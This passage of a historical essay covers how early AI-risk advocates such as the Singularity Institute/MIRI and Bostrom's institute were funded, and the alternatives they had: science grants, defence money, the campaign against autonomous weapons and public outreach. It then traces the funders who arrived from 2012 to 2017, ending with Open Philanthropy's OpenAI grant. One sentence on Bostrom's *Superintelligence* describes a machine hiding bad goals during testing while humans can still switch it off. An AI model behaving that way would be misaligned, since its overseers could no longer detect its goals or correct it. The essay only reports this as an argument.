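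Glinert would still have looked at who was applying. The Andersons both had doctorates and university careers. Arkin had an even stronger record, and *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014, slides) lists a long series of his earlier defence projects. In 2004 Yudkowsky had no degree, and his institute had recently cancelled its programming language. NSF was funding roughly 10,000 of the 33,000 proposals it received each year, but if Yudkowsky had applied alone, his chances would have been much worse.

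A partnership with someone like Hibbard, who had a university post, would have improved the institute's chances of a government grant. From 2008 the institute could also have put forward Goertzel, who had a doctorate in mathematics, though he was more interested in building AGI than in controlling it. There is no sign that it proposed a grant-funded project with either of them.

The application would also have needed a manageable topic. A plausible one was to build a small program that rewrites parts of itself and study whether its original goal survives. That would have been new and untested, and it was closer to the institute's interests than a robot for nursing homes. But with only a few staff, the institute might have spent two years on a toy program and had little time for anything else. The Andersons had promised NSF working systems in limited domains, and in their later work they were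 still refining ethical principles for such domains.

Bostrom's institute at Oxford was better placed to get European funding. Oxford had already joined ENHANCE, a European ethics project, and two other British universities, Reading and Middlesex, were partners in ETHICBOTS. A similar consortium could have included a few months of work on machines more capable than people, under the heading of autonomy and accountability, but it would not have paid for a whole programme on AI risk.

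### What military money might have cost

The defence agencies had the most money and the most specific needs. The Army wanted armed robots that follow the laws of war, and a researcher who preferred to study self-improving software would have struggled to justify that work to it. Defence funding for this research is still tied to weapons. Lockheed Martin and Saab are among the companies working on DARPA's current programme for testing the ethics of autonomous weapons, and ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reports that academics from Arizona and New South Wales have joined too.

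Military sponsors might also have made the danger worse. If Landau-Taylor is right that a government would want superintelligence as a weapon, an advocate who spent years explaining its power to the Pentagon could have started a race to build it.

Defence money would probably have caused a different quarrel with AI ethics researchers. Noel Sharkey, a robotics expert at the University of Sheffield, had warned in 2007 that armed forces might use the ethicists working on robots as an excuse to press ahead without dealing with the risks. Lin and colleagues replied in their Navy report that outsiders could spot this tactic by checking how much money the military gave to ethics research and whether it ignored the experts' advice. But they admitted that people might notice too late to prevent the harm.

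Gebru and Torres's later complaint about the language of "safety" is similar. If the Pentagon had paid the advocates, critics could have made the same complaint about generals instead of billionaires, and could also have objected to surveillance and killing. Participants in the dispute over military robots at least talked to one another, since Lin and colleagues thanked both Arkin and Sharkey for helpful discussions.

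Civilian grants would have been less provocative. The ETHICBOTS researchers studied both discrimination and machine autonomy, so an advocate who joined them would have met people with both concerns ten years before the rift between the two camps became visible. This might not have prevented later hostility, but each side would have found it harder to dismiss the other as strangers.

### Who had a realistic alternative?

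NSF paid for comparable work from 2005, and its exploratory scheme could probably have covered a narrow version of the advocates' question. NSF would have been less likely to pay for research on human extinction or a plan to build a friendly superintelligence. The terms would have been acceptable to someone willing to publish and build a prototype. An NSF grant was a realistic alternative for Hibbard or another researcher with a university post. The institute had a fair chance only with such a researcher as a partner, and Yudkowsky alone had a poor chance.

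European funding suited Bostrom's institute, which had the credentials and knew how to work in a consortium. Its researchers would have had to fit AI risk into a broader project, as they did with human enhancement. Defence funding was realistic mainly for established roboticists, and its terms would have changed the research question most.

The size of these grants also limited how much private funding they could have replaced. The Andersons' first award was about $55,000 a year, and even the maximum of $200,000 over two years would have covered only a fifth of the Singularity Institute's annual costs in early 2011. In 2005, however, the maximum grant would have been twice Thiel's first offer.

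## The campaign against autonomous weapons and the public route, 2000 to 2014

In April 2000, three months before the Singularity Institute existed, the prominent computer scientist Bill Joy described a version of the danger to a large audience and got a strong response. This is evidence against the standard defence's further claim that the public did not care. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he co-chaired a committee that advised the US president on information technology. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in Wired magazine, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. Joy traced his alarm to 1998, when he ran into Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar.

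Joy thought these technologies were unusually dangerous because a small group could misuse them with knowledge alone, without a large factory or rare materials. Anything that could copy itself would multiply the damage. He hoped people would give up the most dangerous research, as the United States had unilaterally given up biological weapons.

By July, Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, was reporting "a lot of buzz" about the article. Joy had repeated his concerns at Aspen Institute forums and on CNN. Wired's editors, introducing the letters that answered Joy, wrote that members of Congress, President Clinton's inner circle, theologians and schoolchildren had joined the discussion. The editors were promoting their own magazine, and several of the letters came from people in computing, including Joy's own chief executive. Among Joy's critics, Brown and Duguid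 compared the debate to the 1950s, when some people expected a nuclear power plant in every home and others expected the apocalypse. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, considered the technologies inevitable and preferred ethical guidelines and oversight.

So in 2000 someone with Joy's reputation could get politicians to discuss human extinction. There is no sign that he or anyone else used the attention to start an organisation with members and a budget. The Singularity Institute was badly placed to do so, because it planned to build the kind of machine he wanted people to give up.

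### What people told pollsters

Pollsters rarely asked about AI before 2014, and they seem never to have asked about an AI catastrophe. These are the surveys that came closest, along with one from 2015 that did ask.

| Date | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Americans | Would AI do more good or more harm? | 39% more harm, 20% more good |
| 2004 | Almost 600 people, online | Will humans become extinct? | 45% yes |
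| February–March 2012 | 26,751 people in 27 EU countries | What is your general view of robots? | More than two thirds positive |
| January–February 2013 | 2,073 people in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia | How likely is it that humans will be wiped out within 100 years? | 24% put it at 50% or more |
| May 2013 | 1,000 Americans | Do you support or oppose autonomous weapons? | 55% opposed |
| March–April 2015 | 1,005 Americans | How worried are you that AI could threaten the existence of the human race? | 44% very or somewhat worried |

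AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists 45 high-quality surveys, the earliest of which has the same results as Monmouth University's 2015 telephone poll. The list omits the 1987 survey that Monmouth cites, so it may also have missed an early question about catastrophe. But if there was one, it had little influence. The advocates could not have known from polls whether the public shared their fear, and neither could the people who later said that the public was indifferent.

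Monmouth conducted its poll the year after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, when the subject was in the news, so the result does not show what people thought in 2005. Still, respondents who had heard nothing about recent developments in AI were about as likely to be worried (47%) as those who had heard a lot (44%). This suggests that the news had not created the worry, and I think the same poll ten years earlier would probably also have found a sizeable minority who were worried. Worry varied more with education, from 54% among people who had not gone beyond high school to 28% among college graduates. The early advocates looked for support mainly among programmers and academics, so they were recruiting from the part of the population least inclined to agree with them.

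The large European survey of 2012 is a poor guide to fears about advanced AI. *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, by Gnambs and Appel, explains that interviewers first told people a robot was "a machine which can assist humans in everyday tasks" and gave examples such as a robot cleaner or a co-worker on a factory floor, which give people little reason to fear extinction. The sponsor also wanted to "improve the image of robots", according to the European Commission's *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012). Even so, Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012) reports widespread concern that robots would take jobs, and outright opposition to using them to care for people. Only 12% of respondents had ever used a robot. On a scale from 0 to 9, the average view of robots fell slightly, from 6.2 in 2012 to 5.8 in 2017.

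People were readier to believe in catastrophe in general. *Beliefs about Human Extinction* (Tonn, 2009) describes the 2004 web survey, which set no time limit, and some respondents expected humanity to last another 5,000 years or more. The 2013 question is more useful because it covered only the next century. *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) calls the answers surprisingly high, but interprets them more as an expression of general unease than as a considered estimate of particular risks. Randle and Eckersley also asked about 23 worldwide concerns, from climate change to online bullying. AI was not among them, and the nearest items were online warfare and technological changes such as social networking.

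Randle and Eckersley's results also show why such fears may not produce donors or activists. Among people who gave humanity at best an even chance of surviving the century, 60% agreed that the future looked so grim that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love", compared with 44% of everyone else. But the two groups were about equally likely to say that people need to transform their way of life to create a better future (77% and 78%).

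Newspapers gave the subject a little attention. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched thirty years of The New York Times and paid online workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI or robots. The workers found 231 mentions of losing control of AI, fewer than eight a year. Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. AI coverage of all kinds rose sharply from late 2009, shortly after the Times ran a front-page story about the AAAI panel, which was meant to reassure people.

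The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, wrote that ordinary people, like science-fiction writers and futurists, tended to "dwell on radical long-term outcomes" and overlook more practical issues. Some panel members thought that concern was growing among the general population. These AI researchers were complaining that the public took too much interest in catastrophe, which is almost the reverse of the advocates' defence. They may have been judging by films and bestsellers, but their complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public was completely indifferent to runaway machines.

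The most likely explanation is that many people were uneasy but few would have donated. Covering the Singularity Institute's $500,000 a year would have taken 10,000 donors at $50 each, or roughly one American adult in 22,000. Far more people than that would have told a pollster they were worried. But the institute would have had to find those donors, convince them that a small institute could help, and ask them again the next year. Charities that can do this usually have a fundraising department, and the institute had only four full-time employees.

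### How the campaign against killer robots began

A few years later, a group of charities did organise people around a fear of machines. Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who had warned about military-funded ethics research, helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small group of experts, in 2009. On 19 October 2012, seven non-governmental organisations (NGOs) met in New York and set up a broader coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Its steering committee, listed in Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, included Sharkey's group, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons since 1957. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch became the coordinator.

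The next month Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *First year of campaigning* describes it as the first detailed NGO report on the problem. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued the first national policy on such weapons. Officials must have been drafting the policy well before the report appeared, so the campaigners cannot take credit for it, but the policy helped show that the subject was not science fiction.

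The coalition launched publicly in London in April 2013. In May a United Nations investigator, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoria on the weapons. That November 117 parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and booby traps, agreed to hold a meeting of experts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. The experts met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, less than 19 months after the seven NGOs had met in New York. The day before the meeting, twenty winners of the Nobel Peace Prize endorsed the proposed ban, according to Human Rights Watch. Wareham told the delegates that the campaign had 51 member organisations in 24 countries (*Campaign to Stop Killer Robots statement by Mary Wareham, HRW*, 2014). Sharkey also debated Ronald Arkin, who had designed an "artificial conscience" for the US Army, at the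 meeting.

Membership figures do not show what the campaign cost in its first two years or who ultimately paid. If technology fortunes funded some of the grants, the campaign would be a weaker counterexample than it looks. But it clearly began with the staff and offices of established organisations. Wareham already worked for Human Rights Watch, so the coalition did not need a new backer to pay its first salary. Human Rights Watch continued to coordinate the campaign until March 2021. By 2020 the campaign had 174 member organisations and enough money to give 82 grants across 62 countries, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022).

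The campaign has been much better at getting governments to talk than to act. In 2024, 166 countries voted for a second UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but Stop Killer Robots' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) still describes momentum "towards negotiating" a treaty. So twelve years after the meeting in New York, the formal negotiations the campaigners wanted had not begun. An advocate who copied their approach could reasonably have expected a seat at international meetings within two years, but no binding rules for at least a decade.

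Ordinary people played a small part in the campaign. For *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013), Carpenter had YouGov ask about the weapons less than three weeks after the London launch, when most respondents had probably never heard of the campaign. Nearly 40% were strongly opposed to the weapons, and 53% supported the campaign for a ban, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. Opposition was strongest on the far left and the far right. Whether respondents read "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons" made no difference to the results. Carpenter concluded that the NGOs were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

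That concern was easy to miss. In the 2012 European survey, 64% of British respondents named military and security work as a priority for robots, according to Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots*. If the NGOs had relied on that figure to judge public concern, they might never have started their campaign. But the respondents may have been picturing bomb-disposal robots, which are hard to object to. Carpenter explained in the survey question that humans pilot today's drones before asking about weapons without human controllers. By December 2020, 62% of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021), though the campaign itself had commissioned that poll.

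### What AI risk lacked, and what its advocates never sought

The weapons the campaign wanted to ban did not exist yet. Human Rights Watch's *New Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) called them "potential future weapons". AI risk advocates were therefore not alone in asking people to worry about imaginary machines, although autonomous weapons were much closer to the drones that armies were already flying.

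The campaigners' main advantage was that they could say exactly what they wanted to forbid: weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. Diplomats can argue about the details of that rule and still picture an army obeying it. An advocate who wanted a similar rule for AI in 2005 would have had to say which programs were too dangerous to write, a problem that better publicity wouldn't have solved. A ban on self-improving software could have covered ordinary programs that learn from experience, and nobody knew how to build the machines that a ban on smarter-than-human AI would have covered. Bill Hibbard had called for a political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines, but no inspector in 2005 could have examined a machine's motives.

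AI risk advocates also lacked a forum. The campaigners against autonomous weapons could attend the regular meeting of the Convention on Conventional Weapons, whose members had set an encouraging precedent in 1995 by banning blinding lasers before any army used them. The convention covers weapons, so a proposal about civilian research would have been outside its scope. The AI risk advocates could not have created an equivalent body themselves, but they could have raised the subject with national governments, for example at the Oxford workshop in 2008.

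The third ingredient, a set of existing organisations with related concerns, was available from the start. Pugwash's scientists had spent more than forty years addressing a technology that could end civilisation. Peace groups knew how to keep a cause going for decades when governments ignored it. There is no sign that the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute asked any of these groups for help before 2014, although writing to them would have taken little effort. Some would surely have found the intelligence explosion absurd, but some common ground would not have been hard to find. Wareham told the delegates in Geneva that the campaign wanted "always human control" over decisions to attack, and the advocates' main concern was how people might lose control of machines.

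### Why the advocates avoided a mass audience

The early advocates worked publicly, but they used their conference, website and essays mainly to find talented recruits and donors. We know why they didn't appeal to a wider public mostly from later recollections, which may make their reasoning seem better than it was at the time.

One reason early advocates neglected public persuasion was that they expected an intelligence explosion. If a small team's program might become superhuman almost overnight, voters and laws would have little effect, and the only useful preparation would be a correct theory of how to make the program safe. A participant in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a LessWrong discussion from 2023, asked whether this belief explained the neglect. Someone replied that most people who worried about AGI in the early years did expect such a jump, but that it probably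 was not the central factor. The reasoning also overlooks funding, because even if only theory mattered, someone had to pay the theorists, and a public campaign can raise money as well as help pass laws.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from spring 2026, explains that the advocates also wanted to avoid public and political attention because they feared it might start a race. It adds that this fear "wasn't paranoid", because Bostrom's bestseller partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. This is the most serious argument against publicity, and Landau-Taylor makes it too. But it counts even more strongly against courting founders and investors, as the advocates did, because they were far more likely to start a company like DeepMind than members of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom were. Publicity would have reached some founders and generals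 too, so an advocate who took the danger seriously might have told no one. It is much harder to justify telling only rich technologists.

Others point to a lack of people. In the 2023 discussion, one defender says that the community was tiny and was mostly computer scientists "with no particular talent at talking to people". For years, the average person cared far more about the economy and health care than about AI risk. Nobody knew what to ask governments for, either, and any plan would have been out of date within a few years. This is a good defence of the individual researchers, but it is less convincing for an institute that could have hired one person who was good at talking to people.

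A volunteer organiser in the same discussion gives the least flattering explanation, recalling that the community's thinkers "had very little faith in the wider info-sphere" and sometimes discouraged people from trying broad outreach. Another participant found that almost everyone he talked to already thought it obvious that nobody should build a godlike AI, because they had seen *The Terminator*. He attributed the failure to make use of this to condescension. The disarmament groups had also faced the problem that a film is a poor basis for policy, and that people whose fears come from one may support the wrong rules. They put a phrase from science fiction in their name and then wrote careful legal reports.

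In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff write that campaigners presented climate change and animal welfare early on as social problems, while people worried about extreme AI risks treated theirs mainly as a technical problem and built an "elite-led project". People who think a problem is mathematical will naturally look for mathematicians and someone to pay them, because ordinary supporters can contribute little to a proof.

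### What a broad coalition needs

By 2026 some of the same people had changed their minds. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, toured to promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. In February the two met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at Stop the AI Race, a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, most of them white men, according to Transformer.

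The crowd was small given how many people dislike AI. In an NBC News poll, American voters' opinion of AI was worse on balance than their opinion of ICE, the country's immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that the protests that mattered would be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, who runs a charity that warns the public about extinction, has come to a similar view, and thinks the movement has to "take side roads" and join parents and neighbours who are already upset.

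The commentator Anton Leicht expects a populist movement to drop the issue of extinction as soon as it conflicts with more popular demands, and he worries that a badly run campaign would damage experts' credibility. There is also a risk of violence. On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in a public chat run by the protest group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. Transformer argues, however, that decades of climate activism have not led to much violence against oil executives, and that organised politics gives angry people a better option.

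Few of the conditions that make a broad coalition possible in 2026 held in 2005. People now encounter AI at work, in their children's homework and in plans for local data centres, and they can name the billionaires in charge. In The New York Times from 2005 to 2009, the keywords most closely tied to AI included search engines, voice recognition, games and GPS, according to Fast and Horvitz. These uses were unlikely to provoke protest. The long-standing fear of job losses might have supported an alliance with trade unions, but automation in 2005 mostly meant factory machinery that had nothing to do with superintelligence.

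A mass movement was therefore out of reach for AI risk advocates, and they lost little by not attempting one. But the campaign against killer robots needed only seven organisations and a coordinator, and it began when most people still had no personal experience of robots.

### Would this route have paid the bills?

Established charities paid for comparable work, but only from 2012. Before that, Sharkey's small committee existed, but there is no record of a funded public campaign about the dangers of AI. An advocate looking for a salary in 2005 would have had to persuade a disarmament group to take up the subject, and such groups did not adopt even its more tangible, military form until 2012.

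Those groups would probably have accepted AI risk as a minor part of a campaign for human control of weapons. They would not have paid for research on friendly AI, which was what the Singularity Institute mostly wanted to do. Joining would have been easy, though, because the coalition was open to any NGO, community group or professional association that supported the ban and was willing to work for it. Supporting a ban on autonomous weapons was compatible in principle with wanting to build a friendly superintelligence, although peace campaigners might have been uneasy about the superintelligence.

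Credentials would have mattered less on this route than on any other. Nobody needed a doctorate to join a campaign, and Yudkowsky's talent for explaining strange ideas to a general audience would have been more useful there than in a grant application.

So the public could not realistically have replaced rich donors as a source of income, except through the few hundred committed supporters the Singularity Institute could already reach. But the advocates could have sought allies in the campaign from 2012. Joining would have brought them into regular contact with human rights organisations and with critics of military AI such as Sharkey, who shared some of the AI ethics researchers' concerns. In April 2013, the month the campaign launched in London, MIRI announced that it would do less public outreach.

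## How other funders arrived, 2012 to 2017

While MIRI was cutting back its outreach, AI risk gained a second university base. In 2012 Jaan Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. Sandberg gives much of the credit to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, who became the centre's first executive director.

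The choice of backers widened quickly over the next five years. By 2017 people working on AI risk had received money from Elon Musk, the European Research Council and Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy, and a large British foundation had paid for a new centre on the future of AI. It was clearly no longer true that nobody else would pay, and the reason for the change affects how we judge the earlier period. The advocates could perhaps have waited for AI researchers to change their minds if the researchers did so for reasons of their own. But if rich patrons persuaded the researchers, taking patrons' money may have been how the advocates got other money later.

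### A book, a conference and a competition

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller, with an endorsement from Bill Gates on the cover. Bostrom developed the worry behind his paperclip example and explained that testing might not reveal a machine's bad goals, because the machine has a reason to behave well while people can still switch it off. Yudkowsky had been saying similar things for years, but Bostrom was an Oxford professor and his book came from Oxford University Press. Sandberg reports that his institute's funding rose substantially after the book's success, and that ordinary people began contacting the university to give small sums.

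In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new volunteer-run organisation in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico. Tallinn was one of FLI's founders and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark was its president. The organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak freely, according to FLI's *AI conference* (2015). FLI's participant list, *The Future of AI* (2015), includes the founders of DeepMind, the president of AAAI and Tom Mitchell, who had sat on AAAI's sceptical panel in 2009. It also includes Bostrom, Bill Hibbard and two researchers from MIRI. Some members of the 2009 panel, which had discussed the advocates' fears without inviting any of them, spent four days with advocates in Puerto Rico.

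Landau-Taylor calls FLI an "Open Philanthropy-funded organization created to popularize Yudkowsky's views on AI". The dates don't fit the claim about funding. According to *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy first promised FLI money around May 2015, four months after the conference, and the money was for research proposals. The claim about FLI's purpose is at least exaggerated. Yudkowsky's ideas had an influence, but the conference participants also included economists who study automation and a lawyer who works on drones and privacy.

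On 15 January Musk promised FLI $10 million for research. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He was referring to the open letter that came out of the conference. The letter can't be the whole explanation, because Musk was already worried. He was an adviser to the Cambridge centre, as CSER (2015) noted when it welcomed his gift.

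FLI used the money to run a grant competition, with about $6 million available in the first round. Nearly 300 applicants from around the world responded within a few months, and 37 projects won grants. Three winning teams proposed to teach AI systems what people prefer by having them observe human behaviour. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon proposed to make AI systems explain their decisions, and Heather Roff proposed to study how people could keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won a grant for work on superintelligent systems. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes shared £1 million. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) said this money would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI.

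Musk's terms required FLI to pay out exactly $2 million in each of three years, which made it hard to spend the whole budget if it chose any shorter projects. FLI also advised finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, perhaps because the sums were too small to be worth the effort, and deep learning, the most important technique in AI at the time, was under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which let FLI fund every proposal its reviewers had put in the top group and eased the problem with the three-year schedule.

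Open Philanthropy described this as the first call for proposals that explicitly sought mainstream academic work on AI safety, so the response is evidence against the idea that academics had simply not been interested. Some of the 300 who responded would no doubt have ignored the same call in 2009, when the subject was less respectable and AI was less capable. But nobody had made such a call before, so the apparent shortage of willing academics was probably due in part to a lack of funding offers.

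### Whose money was it?

These were the main new grants up to 2017:

| Date | Backer | Sum | Recipient | Origin of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | $10m | FLI's grant programme | Technology |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy | $1.2m | FLI's grant programme | Technology |
| 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | £10m | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Soap |
| About 2015 | European Research Council | €2m | Future of Humanity Institute | Taxes |
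| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | About $5.5m | Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley | Technology |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 | MIRI | Technology |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | Future of Humanity Institute | Technology |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30m | OpenAI | Technology |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3.75m | MIRI | Technology |

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, so the largest of the new funders was another technology fortune, though one with a professional staff. At the exchange rates of the time, the Leverhulme and European grants were worth about $17 million together. That is a quarter of the total in the table, or a little over two fifths if OpenAI is left out. (Open Philanthropy made other university grants in 2017, which would lower both shares.)

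The Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council both funded work on AI risk as part of broader research. The Leverhulme centre, which Cambridge led and Oxford joined, studied the effects of present-day AI as well as more distant possibilities. The European grant funded a project on making decisions under radical uncertainty, where the usual advice to take precautions is too vague to help much. Bostrom's researchers could work on AI as part of that project, much as they had once pursued their own questions within a project on human enhancement.

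The Leverhulme Trust is the more telling case for the years before 2012, because it had been funding British academics since 1925 and nobody had to create it. There is no sign that Bostrom's institute asked it to fund a centre on AI in 2006. It might well have refused, since the institute was new and had four researchers and no bestseller.

Governments took longer to fund the safety of advanced AI as a subject in its own right. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation offered up to $20 million for research on safe machine learning systems, with Open Philanthropy as a partner. That year Britain gave £100 million to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In July 2025 the institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research, and by early 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with companies among the contributors. Public funding is now much larger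 than the budgets of the early advocates' two institutes, which together spent well under £2 million in 2010, but some of the public programmes also have private donors.

### Why the mood changed

Bart Selman, who had co-chaired AAAI's 2008–09 panel, recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He thought the main cause was technical progress, above all in machine perception, which was "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years.

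Perception mattered because researchers had treated it as a separate problem. For decades they had developed methods for planning, reasoning and search on the assumption that something else would tell the machine what was around it. A household robot might work out the best order for clearing a table, but only if a programmer had told it where the plates were. Even the self-driving car Stanley, which Sebastian Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind", in Selman's word. Once machines could recognise plates and pedestrians for themselves, fifty years of work on planning suddenly became more useful.

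Selman also listed deep learning, data from large numbers of ordinary people, and heavy spending by Google, Facebook and Baidu. The central ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but had needed far more computing power and data than anyone had then. He admitted that the field had not foreseen this and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

If Selman is right, advocates could have waited. One who had kept a day job until 2012 would have found AI researchers much easier to talk to. The timing supports him, since Russell's panel in Beijing filled its hall in August 2013, a year before *Superintelligence* and well before Musk's gift. But this course would have been hard to choose in 2005. If the researchers themselves did not expect the breakthrough, the advocates could not have planned around it. They also feared that a machine might become superhuman almost overnight,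 so they had little reason to count on several years' notice.

Progress in machine vision explains the mood of AI researchers better than it explains funders' decisions. In 2011 Karnofsky was troubled that so few impressive people endorsed the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy named AI a priority in March 2015, after Bostrom's book had drawn famous admirers and leading AI researchers had attended the Puerto Rico conference. If endorsements changed his mind, the advocates could have sought them sooner, starting with Russell. But Open Philanthropy says that years of informal conversations with MIRI also contributed to its decision to look into the subject.

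The standard defence is strongest if patrons created the alternatives. Tallinn co-founded both CSER and FLI. Musk paid for the competition that drew 300 applicants. The Leverhulme Trust chose Cambridge, where Price had just started CSER with Tallinn, and the European Research Council chose an institute that James Martin's money had kept going for most of a decade. On this account, the advocates could not have gone straight to ordinary funders, because those funders wanted an institution with a record, and somebody had to pay for the institution while it built one.

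I find this persuasive for the universities but much less so for the Singularity Institute, which neither the Leverhulme Trust nor the European Research Council went on to support. The patrons probably needed the technical progress too, since it is hard to imagine the president of AAAI flying to Puerto Rico in 2005 to discuss superintelligence, whoever funded the trip.

### MIRI under review

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI, but only after an unusually thorough examination. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed MIRI's recent papers, and Daniel Dewey, who had moved to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute, spent about 100 hours trying to understand its research agenda. They judged the work to be about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of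 $1.5 million a year and gave $500,000 instead, partly to thank MIRI for its time and for describing the problem early.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would not be impressed without much longer discussions than they had time for. That may be true, but any research institute could say it, and it doesn't help a funder much in deciding what to support. The advisers also thought MIRI's theoretical work especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning has come most of the way to transformative AI, so the advisers seem to have been right on that point.

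Even in 2016, when AI risk was a respectable subject, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI was likely to draw less money from traditional sources than most other research it could support. It was an informed and fairly friendly funder, and it did not expect ordinary funders to make up the difference. It also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. A year later, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). That averaged $1.25 million a year, not far below the annual sum it had refused.

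### The OpenAI grant

Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. Landau-Taylor writes that its founders were inspired by Yudkowsky's arguments and, more immediately, by the Puerto Rico conference, which Musk attended. But when Altman first wrote to Musk about the idea, he gave a more competitive reason. He said it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) likewise describes OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind, and lists Tallinn among its early backers.

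The advocates had spent years arguing that advanced AI would be immensely powerful and might come from a single laboratory. Musk and Altman agreed and concluded that they should have a laboratory. Most of the advocates would have objected to that conclusion, particularly to the plan to make the technology open to everyone, but it was understandable. Landau-Taylor had worried about exactly this in 2013, and the record mostly supports his concern.

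In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership. Karnofsky would join the board, oversee safety and governance with another member, and visit OpenAI about once a week. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected much more benefit from this partnership than from what the money bought.

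Open Philanthropy argued that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years and that, if it did, one of a few leading laboratories would probably build it. OpenAI and DeepMind looked to it like the best candidates. It thought an outsider on such a laboratory's board could encourage safety research there and would understand the situation better when it became urgent. It also thought researchers elsewhere might take safety more seriously if a leading laboratory did. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had disagreed with OpenAI about openness, since some breakthroughs might be too dangerous to share, but it no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

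The forecast was very good. Few people in early 2017 would have predicted that a nonprofit with little to sell would become one of the most important companies in the world. But the forecast's accuracy doesn't settle whether the seat was worth having.

Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell analyst, objected within weeks in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017). He observed that the $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI's backers had pledged. If OpenAI hardly needed the money, he reasoned, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. If it did need the money, Open Philanthropy was helping to expand an organisation that Hoffman thought was making the danger worse. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which agrees with the table above.

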